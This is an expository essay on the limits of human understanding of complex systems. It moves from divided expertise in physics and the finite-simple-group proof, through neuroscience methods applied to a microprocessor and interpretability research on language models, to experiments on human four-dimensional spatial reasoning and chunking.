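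Someone who can't follow an expert's reasons can't easily tell whether he is an expert. Hardwig concedes much of this. A patient can ask other doctors about her cardiologist, but then she is relying on them instead, and impostors will sometimes fool her. Hardwig also observes that an expert's bias or dishonesty matters more to lay people than to colleagues, who can test the expert's arguments and will detect it. So it is safer to trust a specialist whose colleagues can check his work. If only one person understands a part of a result, nobody else can catch his mistakes.

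For engineers and scientists, the difference between knowing and understanding matters more than the choice between Hardwig's two answers. The journal's reader can learn the result through trust, but she can't learn that way how to find the mistake if the number is wrong. The 99 authors can look for it together, because each part of the work has somebody who knows it well. In that practical sense they have mastered the experiment, whichever of them we say knows the result.

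### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians have divided up an even larger task. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The five rotations that leave a regular pentagon looking the same form a group. A finite group is simple if it doesn't break down into smaller groups. The pentagon's group is simple, while the six rotations of a regular hexagon break down into a group of two and a group of three.

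Every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, according to the theorem stated in Groupprops' *Classification of finite simple groups*. Mathematicians can prove something about all finite simple groups by checking the families and the exceptions in turn, without studying the proof that the list is complete. *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018) discusses proofs that depend on the theorem in this way.

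Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, counts more than 100 mathematicians who worked over more than 30 years to prove that the list of finite simple groups is complete. When they declared the proof finished in 1981, it ran to 300 to 500 articles and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. Its length is uncertain, because University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* gives about 20,000 pages in more than 500 articles, a difference too large for later additions alone to explain easily.

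A determined reader could still read the whole proof. At five pages a day, 10,000 pages would take five and a half years, and 20,000 would take eleven. Following a result takes less time than producing it, so the limit on what one person can master is less absolute than it would seem from the physicists' 160 person-years. But someone who had read each page once would still be far from understanding the proof well enough to repair it, and a person who spent eleven years on this would have little time for anything else.

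After mathematicians announced that the proof was complete, they found a gap in its analysis of one class of groups, called quasithin. Michael Aschbacher, a leading figure in the project, and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes of about 1,200 pages. *The Classification* reports that they found no new groups, so the list did not change. In an article that year, excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that the proof's length and complexity set it apart from ordinary proofs, and that it had been a bit controversial even in the 1980s.

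For about two decades, people who used the theorem were relying on a proof that nobody had finished. Hardwig argues that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. For quasithin groups, nobody had it. A mathematician who used the list would not have noticed the gap and would still have got the right answers, because the gap did not affect the list. *The Classification* describes a related worry, that somebody may have wrongly ruled out a group because he had no strong conviction that it existed. The list would then be missing a group, and proofs that relied on it might be wrong.

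Mathematicians could also lose their understanding of the proof even if every page survives. Steingart, who refers to the proof's "uninvention" in the subtitle of her history, emphasises how much the work depended on meeting face to face. If the specialists explained some of it only in conversation, the articles alone may not be enough for later readers to recover what the specialists understood.

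Hardwig's two answers lead to different conclusions if the last specialist dies. A younger mathematician could still know the theorem on trust, since her reason for believing it is that competent people once checked it. But if only the group knew it, through its members' understanding, then the group would no longer know it. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell examine what group knowledge means for this proof in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*. The specialists' understanding could help with repairs only if somebody acquired it again.

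A small group of mathematicians has been working to prevent this loss by writing a new, unified proof. The project began in the 1980s, and *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described them as partway through. Solomon was a professor emeritus by the time he published a progress report, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*. The new proof should be easier to read. Rewriting any part of it properly also requires understanding that part, so the project produces some specialists, though not many.

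### Parts that nobody has ever understood

The physicists and mathematicians could divide their work because somebody came to understand each part deeply, although for quasithin groups this happened late. Programmers could safely ignore the processor partly for the same reason. There have never been people who understand every part of a large language model's weights this deeply. A user who wants to know why she should trust an answer can turn to the people who trained the model, but they mostly can't explain the weights either.

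Her trust may still be reasonable. Suppose testers ask a model 1,000 questions and it answers 990 correctly. The testers then have evidence of their own, so the chain can end with them. But their evidence only covers questions like the ones they asked. A person who understood the mechanism could say why the model got the other ten wrong, and whether it would also fail on an unfamiliar kind of question.

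Faults in a neural network are also harder to repair than gaps in a proof, because nobody has understood the network part by part. Aschbacher and Smith knew what was missing from the classification of finite simple groups because mathematicians had divided the problem into cases and written down their arguments for others to follow. A researcher who finds a fault in a network has no such division to start from. Someone must first find out whether the network has distinct parts, and where they are, before anyone can specialise in one.

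People may still be able to understand a system that nobody designed. Nobody designed charmed particles, and there were no experts on them until physicists began to study them. People can divide the work of studying such a system, but at first they have no specialists to rely on. If they gave the work to an AI system, they would have the same problem unless somebody could check its explanations.

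## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Researchers have methods for finding the parts of a neural network, but the methods are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understood at every level.

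### The chip and the three games

The MOS 6502 and a nearly identical chip were the processors in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's game console. A group called Visual6502 removed the casing from some of these chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. A computer can simulate the chip from this map well enough to run the original games. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, giving the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, which is more complete access than neuroscientists have ever had to a brain.

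Jonas and Kording used three games, Space Invaders, Donkey Kong and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours. The simulation was too slow to play, and nobody had reconstructed the hardware that handles a joystick, so each game only started up and ran without a player for ten simulated seconds.

They also said that a satisfying account of the chip would cover how it reads, decodes and carries out instructions, and the layers of parts that do this, from transistors and logic gates up to adders and registers. Most computer science undergraduates learn this account, so it was easy to see how close each method came to it.

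### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists often try to learn what a brain area does by finding out what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with single transistors. They forced each one permanently on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 no game would start. Another 200 stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

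The 186 transistors belong to circuits with simple, general functions, such as adders. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of them are specifically for Donkey Kong. Someone who found a brain cell that an animal needed for only one of three tasks might reason the same way and conclude that the cell was for that task.

Damage to an adder could stop only one of the three games. Suppose a damaged transistor keeps the adder from carrying out of the third column. Adding 20 and 4 in binary requires that carry, so the adder now gives 16 instead of 24. Adding 16 and 4 doesn't, so it still gives 20. If Donkey Kong adds 20 and 4 while starting up, and the other two games happen not to need that carry, the transistor will look specific to Donkey Kong. A fourth game might need it too, and Donkey Kong might stop needing it if its programmer changed one number.

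The experiment shows that Donkey Kong won't start without the transistor, but not that the transistor's job is to run Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they had controlled the code and made the processor repeat the same arithmetic at every step. Then the transistors it needed would have been related to that arithmetic. This is much harder to arrange in a brain, since almost any behaviour involves several kinds of computation at once.

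### Patterns in the activity

Jonas and Kording also recorded the undamaged chip, treating each time a transistor switched on as the equivalent of a nerve cell firing. They compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the pixel the system had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned, meaning that their activity depended closely on brightness. Neuroscientists plot this kind of relationship as a tuning curve to work out what cells in the visual system do. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five tuned transistors they examined was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed between stages of the game.

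The researchers then looked for correlations among 64 transistors. The group as a whole was strongly coordinated, even though most pairs were so weakly correlated that the transistors seemed to act independently. Shuffling the recordings to break any connection between transistors greatly changed the number that switched on together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in brains and often hope to use it to learn how cells interact. In the chip, the interactions are very simple, and the statistics gave little idea of what the transistors were computing.

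Methods that worked on larger groups did a little better. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections picked out those that store a value between ticks of the chip's clock, although the chip physically has only one type of transistor. Average activity in different regions showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one region helped predict activity in another. The test correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the registers, but wrongly suggested that during Pitfall the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, does not affect the other registers.

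Dimensionality reduction, the most relevant method for a system with thousands of dimensions, replaces a long list of numbers with a short one that keeps most of the pattern. At each moment the chip's state was a list of 3,510 numbers. Jonas and Kording approximated it as a mixture of six underlying signals, a number they chose because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the six with 25 signals they knew the chip used. One closely followed the clock, and another followed the signal that determines whether the chip reads or writes memory.

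Both signals are real, and the chip couldn't work without them. But someone who knew only the clock and the read-write signal wouldn't know that the chip contains an adder, or even that it follows instructions. They are poor coarse variables because they summarise a lot of activity but predict little about what the chip is computing. Jonas and Kording suggest some reasons. Starting up three games uses only some of the chip's abilities. The method also assumes that the underlying signals add together, although transistors don't combine that way. And it produces a flat list of signals, although the chip is organised as a hierarchy.

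### Two lessons

Jonas and Kording conclude that researchers should test a method on a system they understand before they trust it on one they don't. More data would not have helped, since complete data were already available. They allow that a neuroscientist might be able to understand a microprocessor, but not with current approaches. They accept that a brain is not a processor, but see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

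This lesson also applies to research on neural networks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that many interpretability methods resemble those of brain imaging. Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple formula for predicting a property of the input from a layer's activations, which is essentially equivalent to an established technique for analysing brain scans. A probe can have the same weakness as a tuning curve, because a network's activations may be correlated with a property that the network never uses. According to the review, current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons.

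Researchers can also miss structure by studying the wrong units. A register consists of many transistors connected in a certain way, so a researcher who studies transistors one at a time can easily miss it. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. According to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), researchers in both neuroscience and deep learning have realised that the activity of single neurons is often not enough to explain a computation. That doesn't tell them which units to study instead. The chip's designers built it as a hierarchy, but Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a hierarchy can summarise the brain. Nobody knows whether one can summarise a large neural network either.

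### Bushnaq's argument from generalisation

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thinks networks do have better units. In September 2023 he debated this with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had just published a critique of the field. In the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Bushnaq imagines someone with a record of every transistor in his laptop. In his view, she should look for a way to translate the transistors' activity back into something like program code, rather than ask whether a particular transistor is related to Safari, the web browser. She would then find that the browser and the operating system are separate programs that don't interact much, and she could study each of their functions in isolation.

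Bushnaq argues that a network must also have a simpler description because it generalises, meaning that it performs well on data it wasn't trained on. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial with that many adjustable numbers could also fit a huge collection of text, but it would do terribly on new text because it would basically be a lookup table. GPT-3 can handle new text, so Bushnaq concludes that the algorithm it learned is much simpler than the list of its weights. He also concludes that neurons are probably not the units of the simpler description.

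Part of his reasoning is that many different settings of the weights make a network do exactly the same thing. Take the formula *y* = *a* × *b* × *x*, which has two parameters. If *y* = 6*x* fits the data, then *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 will work, as will any other pair whose product is 6. These solutions form a curve, so the formula is only as complex as one with a single parameter. Bushnaq says that trained networks are vastly simpler than their parameter counts suggest for the same reason. Segerie called this probably one of the best arguments he had heard that interpretability is feasible.

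The argument still has gaps. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still debate whether simplicity explains generalisation in networks with so many parameters. They prove that a network with a short enough description will do about as well on new data as on its training data. Bushnaq needs the converse, that a network which does well on new data has a short description. Their experiments give him some support. On two collections of images, their estimate of description length had correlations above 0.9 with how much worse networks did on new pictures than on training pictures.

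Their way of measuring a description's length also shows that a short description may explain nothing. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same pictures, the same untrained network and the same training program, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them in batches. Bob trains on each batch as it arrives, so his network predicts the next labels better and Alice can send them in fewer bits. Once he has all the labels, he can train a network with exactly the same weights as hers without her sending any of them. The message can be short if the network learns well, but Bob learns nothing from it about how the network recognises a cat.

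### Short enough for a person

Bushnaq admitted that it was a further "leap of faith" to assume that the short description would look like an algorithm someone could follow step by step. Segerie objected that nothing in the argument showed that people could understand the description. One commenter on the transcript thought that even if a network's effective size fell from a trillion numbers to 100 million, it would still be far too much for anyone to comprehend. Reading 100 million numbers at one a second would take more than three years without a break.

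Length may not be the main obstacle, though. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person could read that many in just over a day, but they say people cannot understand these compressed networks in any meaningful sense. They say that even networks that recognise handwritten digits, a much easier task, cannot readily be put into a form that people can read.

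A compressed computer file has the same problem. It is shorter than the original text but harder to read, because compression removes the repetition that made each part understandable on its own. So a network's success on new data may be evidence of a short description, but it is very little evidence that people could learn the parts of that description separately.

Segerie also brought up a study in which researchers worked out how GPT-2, an older language model, chooses between "John" and "Mary" to continue a sentence. He thought the work was excellent, but found the description huge for such a simple choice, and it didn't account for all of the model's performance. Bushnaq answered that the description was unwieldy because the researchers had divided the model in the wrong way. But he could say the same about any failure until somebody proposed a better way to divide the model.

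He has since proposed one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a forerunner of his later work, defined a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest total description of its behaviour, averaged over its training data. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a small language model into pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in a layer's input by adding another direction to the output. The pieces, plus a small remainder, must add up to the original weights. For any given input, as few pieces as possible should matter. The researchers should be able to remove the others in any combination without affecting the model's output, which is a much stricter test than removing transistors one at a time.

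The model has 67 million parameters, and the method found 9,972 pieces in use, of which about 205 mattered at any one position in a text. A hundred people could study about a hundred pieces each. In one case, Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model closes an angle bracket. When they removed two pieces, the probability of the correct bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing marks instead. They also traced what passes between the pieces, so their case for what these two do is stronger than the case for calling something a Donkey Kong transistor. They showed the main pathways with 14 pieces but say that the full computation is far more intricate.

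However, the model lost a lot of its ability when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that the method marked as important. It then predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. They also had a computer search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to remove, and it found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. They do not want a method to resist such a search completely, because the search can exploit random noise in unused parts, but they think a better method could resist it much more.

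They also tried to edit the model, which is a good test of understanding. Changing one piece made it predict that every emoticon would be a surprised face, though with some side effects. Ordinary retraining on 947 examples did better, and they had chosen the task because it seemed to involve few pieces. They call their explanations incomplete because they can show which pieces influence which, but not yet the exact calculation. They also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is, which is what Bushnaq's argument was about.

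So the method provides candidate parts for a small model, but people can't rely on them. It is also unclear how the number of parts grows with a model's size. If it grew in proportion, GPT-3 would have about 26 million parts.

### Memorised skills and rewriting

Segerie doubted that every skill has a short description. Strong chess players memorise what to do in many endgames, and a chess program might do the same. Bushnaq accepted that networks contain some stored data but thought this would be the easy part. Once researchers recognised it as a database, they could set it aside and study what triggers a lookup.

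This is a good answer if the stored data are separate from everything else. Engineers could understand the Pentium's division table without memorising its entries, but knowing what the table was for did not reveal that some entries were wrong. A mathematical rule determines what each of those entries should be, whereas a fact such as who somebody's mother was doesn't follow from any rule, so people would have to check it against evidence outside the network. They can do that without understanding the network deeply, but they would first need to find where the network stores the fact.

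His other argument was that it may be easier to rewrite a system than to decode it. He imagined a software engineer new to a company who finds a bug in a module she doesn't understand well. She can patch the module, or she can work out from first principles what it should do and write a new one. Segerie thought writing a new one would be much easier, and that the same was true of GPT-4. He would rather use language models to help people write and refine ordinary code that does the same things.

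Bushnaq replied that people had tried for a long time to write programs that could handle language from scratch, without much success. He thought the coding assistants of 2023 couldn't help, because they could only do what human programmers already knew how to do. That may not be true of later models. If a model did write such a program, people could in principle read it, but it might be extremely long, since it would still have to contain all those facts about the world.

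The comparison is also flawed because the engineer's code is already divided into modules. She can replace one after finding out how the rest of the program uses it. To rewrite one part of a network, someone would first have to decode enough of the network to find that part. Rewriting the whole system avoids this step and might be the better choice for someone who only wants a system that people can master, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the original network.

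### Knowing the training code

Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how a network learns, because people understand the training code much better than the weights. They observe that a trained network's weights, unlike the code, are of little use beyond the exact task the network already does. They similarly advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

Knowing the code well is real understanding, and it probably supports a kind of intuition. People who train networks often look at graphs of activations and weight adjustments to see whether learning has stalled. They get feedback on every run, so they have a chance to learn which patterns indicate a problem. Lillicrap and Kording don't test how quick or accurate such judgments are, but by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, people who train networks could well become skilled at making them.

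However, this would be intuition for training, not for the trained network. Suppose an expert runs the same code twice, once on correctly labelled photographs and once on photographs with many of the cats labelled as dogs. She understands both runs equally well, but her knowledge of the code doesn't help her tell which list of weights came from which run. If she knows what data each network learned from, she can make some rough predictions, such as that one will often call a cat a dog. But to explain how either network classifies a particular photograph, she would have to study its weights and activations.

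## People trained in a four-dimensional maze

People learn three-dimensional geometry by moving around in three-dimensional space. Nobody has moved around in four dimensions, but a computer can simulate a fourth direction, at right angles to the usual three, and let people practise in it. Experiments with these simulations involve far fewer than thousands of dimensions, but they test whether people can extend their sense of space beyond three at all.

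### The maze

In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, Aflalo and Graziano (2008) gave five adults a computer game to play at home. The player sees a corridor from the inside and can turn or move forwards and backwards. The corridor has four straight stretches, each three to six cubes long, joined by right-angle bends. One bend goes left or right, one goes up or down, and one goes "hot" or "cold", the names for the two directions along the fourth dimension. At the end, the player has to turn to face the start, which is hidden behind the bends. The program then shows how many degrees off the player was.

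Hot and cold work like the other directions. If a player turns right, the corridor that was ahead is now on her left, and if she turns towards hot, it is now on her cold side. The program calculates how light in such a space would fall on a flat screen, much as an ordinary game does for three dimensions. It also tints hotter objects red and colder ones blue, but a bend towards hot still looks like a dead end to a beginner.

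Participants typically played for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks, and could also choose two- and three-dimensional mazes. They had little chance to memorise the four-dimensional ones, because the program picked each at random from 100. The fastest learner needed about 30 runs.

| Participant | Runs in 4-D | Minutes in 4-D | Average error, first ten runs | Average error, last ten runs | Last ten runs in 3-D |
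|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97.2° | 15.7° | 17.0° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 78.6° | 15.6° | 13.3° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64.3° | 7.6° | 11.6° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62.1° | 16.8° | 6.6° |
| 5 | 164 | 215 | 72.5° | 28.1° | 14.8° |

### The 28-degree benchmark

Someone who points at random will be off by 90 degrees on average. A player who ignores one stretch of the corridor can do much better without any grasp of the fourth dimension.

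If all four stretches are 4 cubes long and each runs along a different direction, the start is 4 cubes away along each direction, at (4, 4, 4, 4). A player who leaves out the first stretch will aim at (0, 4, 4, 4). Multiplying the two aims entry by entry and adding the products gives 48. Dividing 48 by both lengths, 8 and about 6.93, gives 0.866, which is the cosine of the angle between the aims, so the player is off by 30 degrees.

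The stretches in the real mazes varied in length. Aflalo and Graziano simulated a player with perfect three-dimensional skill and no four-dimensional skill, and it was off by 28 degrees on average. When they made the simulated player as imprecise in three dimensions as participant 1, its average error rose to 38 degrees. A person's average error has to be clearly below 28 degrees to show that they are using all four stretches.

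Four of the five participants succeeded after roughly 1.5 to 5.5 hours in the four-dimensional mazes. Their average errors over the last ten runs ranged from 7.6 to 16.8 degrees, and two of them were slightly more accurate in four dimensions than in three.

The four successful participants didn't improve steadily. Participant 1 started at chance and improved quickly for about 20 runs, then stayed at around 46 degrees for the next 120. The error then began to fall again, and was well below the benchmark within about 30 more runs. The other three also had a plateau, although participant 3's was over by run 30. Aflalo and Graziano suggest that people first got used to the keys, then relied on three-dimensional reasoning, and finally began to understand the four-dimensional layout. However, participant 1's error during the plateau was larger than three-dimensional reasoning required. It was close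 to the 45-degree error that a player in the example above would make by leaving out two stretches instead of one.

Participant 1 would have seemed unable to learn the task if the experiment had ended after 100 runs. Participant 5, who gave up after about 160 runs with an error of 28.1 degrees, may have stopped too early or may have been unable to improve further. The benchmark is too strict for participant 5 because it assumes perfect three-dimensional skill, and this participant was off by 14.8 degrees even in three dimensions. Participant 5 may have used the fourth direction somewhat, but ten runs are too few to tell.

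### Geometry or bookkeeping

The psychologist Ranxiao Wang objected that people could solve the maze by algebra, without forming any representation of four-dimensional space (reported in Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh's 2020 review of this research, *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*).

One way to do this is to keep a list. Suppose a player walks 5 cubes and turns right, walks 3 and turns up, walks 4 and turns towards hot, and then walks 6. Each turn moves the stretch she has just walked from behind her to the side she turned towards. When she stops, the start is therefore 5 cubes to her right, 3 up, 4 towards hot and 6 behind. She still has to convert the list into an aim, but the score after each run helps her learn how.

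Aflalo and Graziano argue that no simple trick for handling the extra dimension would work, because every turn mixes the directions. They are right that a player can't navigate in three dimensions and track the fourth separately. But a player could keep a list that treats all four directions alike and update it with a short rule.

Intuition, as defined earlier, means judging quickly without working the answer out. Participant 3's runs averaged nearly two minutes in four dimensions, compared with about 50 seconds in three. Those times include walking down the corridor, but they were long enough for some calculation. Participants also played at home, where they could have kept the list on paper. Aflalo and Graziano say they don't know what mental strategies people used. The experiment is good evidence that some adults can learn to solve a four-dimensional problem reliably, but weaker evidence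 that they developed an intuition for it. Repeated calculation can become habit, but testing whether it did would require a time limit.

Some tasks in four dimensions need even less geometry. Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D* describes earlier experiments at the University of California, Irvine, in which people searched 18 connected rooms for a yellow box and then hurried back to the first room. They soon got faster as they learned the rooms' layout and appearance. In a sparser maze, they had to estimate the direction and distance of the first room instead. Everyone improved, but only two people could account for every kind of four-dimensional rotation.

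### Judging four-dimensional objects

Feedback helps people learn, but Ogmen and colleagues warn that it can also help them find a superficial cue that earns a good score. Ambinder and colleagues avoided this problem in 2009 by giving no feedback. Four adults in virtual reality looked at four-dimensional relatives of the tetrahedron, shown one three-dimensional slice at a time, as a medical scan shows a body in flat slices. They judged either the distance between two corners or an angle. According to Ogmen and colleagues, the true values accounted for 29% to 81% of the variation in the answers, depending on the person and the task.

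Ambinder and colleagues concluded that people had relied on visual imagery rather than algebra, but they called the imagery primitive and short-lived. Wang, who had worked on that experiment, later objected that lengths and angles are only one- and two-dimensional properties. She had three adults judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume, and their answers also correlated with the true values. She and a critic then argued over whether judging hypervolume requires a four-dimensional representation.

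*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can tell if a moving object is keeping its shape. Six students, one of them an author, looked into a virtual-reality headset on a fixed rack and saw two cubes or two hypercubes, the four-dimensional counterparts of cubes. Both rotated, but one also changed shape, and the students had three seconds to pick the one that kept its shape. The researchers excluded one student, who was right 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The other five scored between 65% and 83% and were about equally accurate with cubes and hypercubes. In a second experiment, the same five wore the headset and could move their heads, and they scored between 90% and 100%.

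With only five people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two tasks were equally hard. In the part with head movement, the number of dimensions did significantly affect response times. The objects also changed shape along the three ordinary directions, so a student might have noticed the change without understanding the fourth. Accuracy didn't improve significantly with practice, and the researchers suggest that people may have used visual abilities they already had. They call the result "3 1/2 D perception" because participants used four-dimensional information but showed no evidence of fully experiencing a four-dimensional object.

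Practice mattered in a pilot experiment from *The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland. People decided whether two flat pictures of four-dimensional block shapes showed the same shape or mirror images. When the shapes kept changing and there was no feedback, they did little better than chance. With immediate feedback, they did reliably better. With a single shape that had become familiar, they were almost always right, even without feedback.

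This fits the account of intuition as recognition, in which practice builds a store of familiar cues. But someone who knows one object from every side may have learned only that object, not the space it is in. The maze players give better evidence of learning the space, because they had to navigate corridors they had rarely or never seen.

Most of these experiments used only a few people. Ogmen and colleagues describe a larger one by Miwa and colleagues, in which twelve people could spend up to three hours exploring a hypercube before they had to navigate it. Eight of them reached at least 70% of the checkpoints, three did poorly and one dropped out.

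Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz (2021), in *Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning*, tested 70 people, including 22 "experts" with a background in mathematics or physics. Participants spent ten minutes turning a hypercube with two hand controllers. Before and after, they tried to tell genuine hypercubes from impossible ones and to rotate one hypercube until it matched another. On average, 58% of the shapes they accepted were genuine before the practice and 67% afterwards. The experts ended at 74% and the others at 64%, although the two groups had not differed significantly at the start. The experts also matched 3.82 hypercubes in eight minutes, up from 3.05, while the others barely improved.

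Everyone took both tests twice, with the same matching problems each time, and no group skipped the ten minutes of handling, so some of the gain may have come from practice on the tests. Experts still reported trial and error, and one described slowly trying several axes to see which worked. Handling may not be essential. In *A case study on human learning of four-dimensional objects in virtual reality*, Wang (2009) found that an experienced observer could learn to judge distances just by watching, but this was only one person.

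Rotation seems a particularly hard part of four-dimensional geometry. In *Human comprehension of 4-dimensional rotation*, people practised turning a hypercube to a target position over five sessions, but their overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.0767). Only those who began on the day they watched the introductory video improved significantly (p = 0.0406), which is weak evidence because a result in one subgroup can easily arise by chance.

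### From 6 planes of rotation to 8,386,560

Each extra dimension adds more ways to rotate than the one before. A simple rotation happens in a plane defined by two directions. Turning right, for example, involves the forward and rightward directions and leaves up and down unchanged. Three dimensions have three such pairs: forward and right (which pilots call yaw), forward and up (pitch), and right and up (roll). The maze's fourth direction can pair with each of the other three, so it adds three more planes, for a total of six.

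In a space of *n* dimensions, each pair of directions defines a plane. Each direction can pair with *n* − 1 others, but multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 planes. For an activation vector of 4,096 numbers, that is 4,096 × 4,095 / 2, or 8,386,560. In an earlier experiment, Collins and colleagues had some people control a hypercube with six dials, one for each plane. A similar control panel for 4,096 dimensions would need more than eight million dials, and turning each for one second would take 97 days.

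A space with 4,096 dimensions has 8,386,560 planes, so nobody could learn it if each plane needed separate practice. Aflalo and Graziano favor a more hopeful interpretation, in which the brain navigates with general rules rather than a built-in three-dimensional map. A quarter turn in any plane follows the same rule, which is to swap two coordinates and reverse the sign of one of them. Someone who learned that rule in the four-dimensional maze, and not just the turns in its six planes, should learn a five-dimensional maze, which has ten planes, faster than they learned the first. Aflalo and Graziano stopped at four dimensions, so their results don't show whether the players learned the rule or only the individual turns.

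Skill in three dimensions would be almost no help in a space with thousands. If a corridor has four equal stretches, each along a different dimension, a player who takes only three into account is off by 30 degrees. With 4,096 such stretches, the error from using only three would be about 88 degrees, which is hardly better than guessing. In four dimensions, the participants could start with a partial solution and improve on it, but learners in 4,096 dimensions would have no such starting point, so they would need an intuition that does not rest on pictures of ordinary space.

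### How many variables people can consider together

A simple rule can be hard to apply if a person has to consider many numbers together. Psychologists used to measure mental capacity by the number of separate items a person can hold in mind. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring it by the complexity of the relations a person can process. For example, "larger than" relates two things, while addition relates three, the two numbers added and their sum.

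In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested for a limit by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Two variables interact if the effect of one depends on the other. For example, fertiliser and soil interact if fertiliser helps crops more in sandy soil than in clay. If the size of that difference depends on whether the field is irrigated, the interaction is three-way, and if it also depends on the crop, it is four-way. The researchers chose these problems because people can't easily split them into smaller ones. Someone who ignores irrigation will get the answer wrong even if she understands the effect of soil.

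People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the limit. *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), a blog post, quotes a summary saying that the participants were academics who were used to such data, so lack of training doesn't seem to explain the result. People might do better, though, if the problems were presented in some way other than graphs.

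When it announced the findings, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that an overloaded worker may simplify a task and leave something out. Aflalo and Graziano interpret the plateau similarly, since a player who reasons in three dimensions is also solving a simplified version of the maze.

The limit of four variables doesn't cap the number of dimensions people can learn. A maze player can deal with one stretch at a time and never has to consider all four dimensions together. People can manage many dimensions the same way if each contributes separately. A patient person could work out the weighted sum in a neuron with 4,096 inputs by adding one product at a time.

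Building intuition becomes much harder when the effect of one variable depends on others. The formula that counts planes of rotation also counts pairs of variables, so 4,096 variables form 8,386,560 pairs that might interact, and more than 11 billion groups of three. A network may use only a tiny fraction of these interactions, but anyone trying to understand it has to find out which ones.

### Chunking

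People often get around such limits by chunking, which means treating several items as one familiar unit. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, described how people can hold more information by recoding it this way. For example, someone who knows the binary numbers from 0 to 7 can read the twelve digits 101000111010 in threes, as 5, 0, 7 and 2, leaving only four items to remember.

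Chunking seems to increase how much each unit contains, but not how many units a person can hold. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of research on working memory, puts the central limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults. People who have learned words in pairs can recall about as many pairs as they otherwise could single words, so they recall about twice as many words.

In principle, chunks within chunks could cover a very large system. If each chunk combined four smaller ones, six levels would be enough for 4,096 (4⁶) numbers, and a person would never have to consider more than four things together. Engineers use a similar arrangement when they build adders from logic gates and processors from adders.

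But a chunk is only useful if a person can forget what is inside it. The digits 101 can become a 5 because nothing is lost, and an engineer can treat an adder as one unit because its output depends only on its inputs. If a number inside one chunk changes the effect of a number in another, anyone predicting the result has to open both chunks and has more variables to track again. Halford's participants faced this difficulty by design, because every variable in a problem affected how the others worked. So chunking can overcome the limit for a network only if most interactions stay within groups, or if a few summary numbers can describe how the groups affect one another.

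Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, looked for chunks in the activity of neural networks. They trained a small network on letter sequences in which ABCD kept recurring, and found that recurring patterns of activity accompanied that sequence. From these patterns they could work out the network's input perfectly, even on sequences held back for testing. For larger networks, including the language model LLaMA, one of their methods averages the activity over every appearance of a word such as "cheese" and keeps the neurons that stay close to their average. By altering such patterns in LLaMA, they could activate or suppress the associated concept.

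This method requires researchers to know in advance which word or pattern to look for. Wu and colleagues note that it may also work less well if the network represents the same word differently in different contexts, because averaging blurs the differences. They also developed a method that searches for recurring patterns without this advance knowledge, but a researcher still has to find out what each pattern means before she can use it as a chunk in her own thinking.

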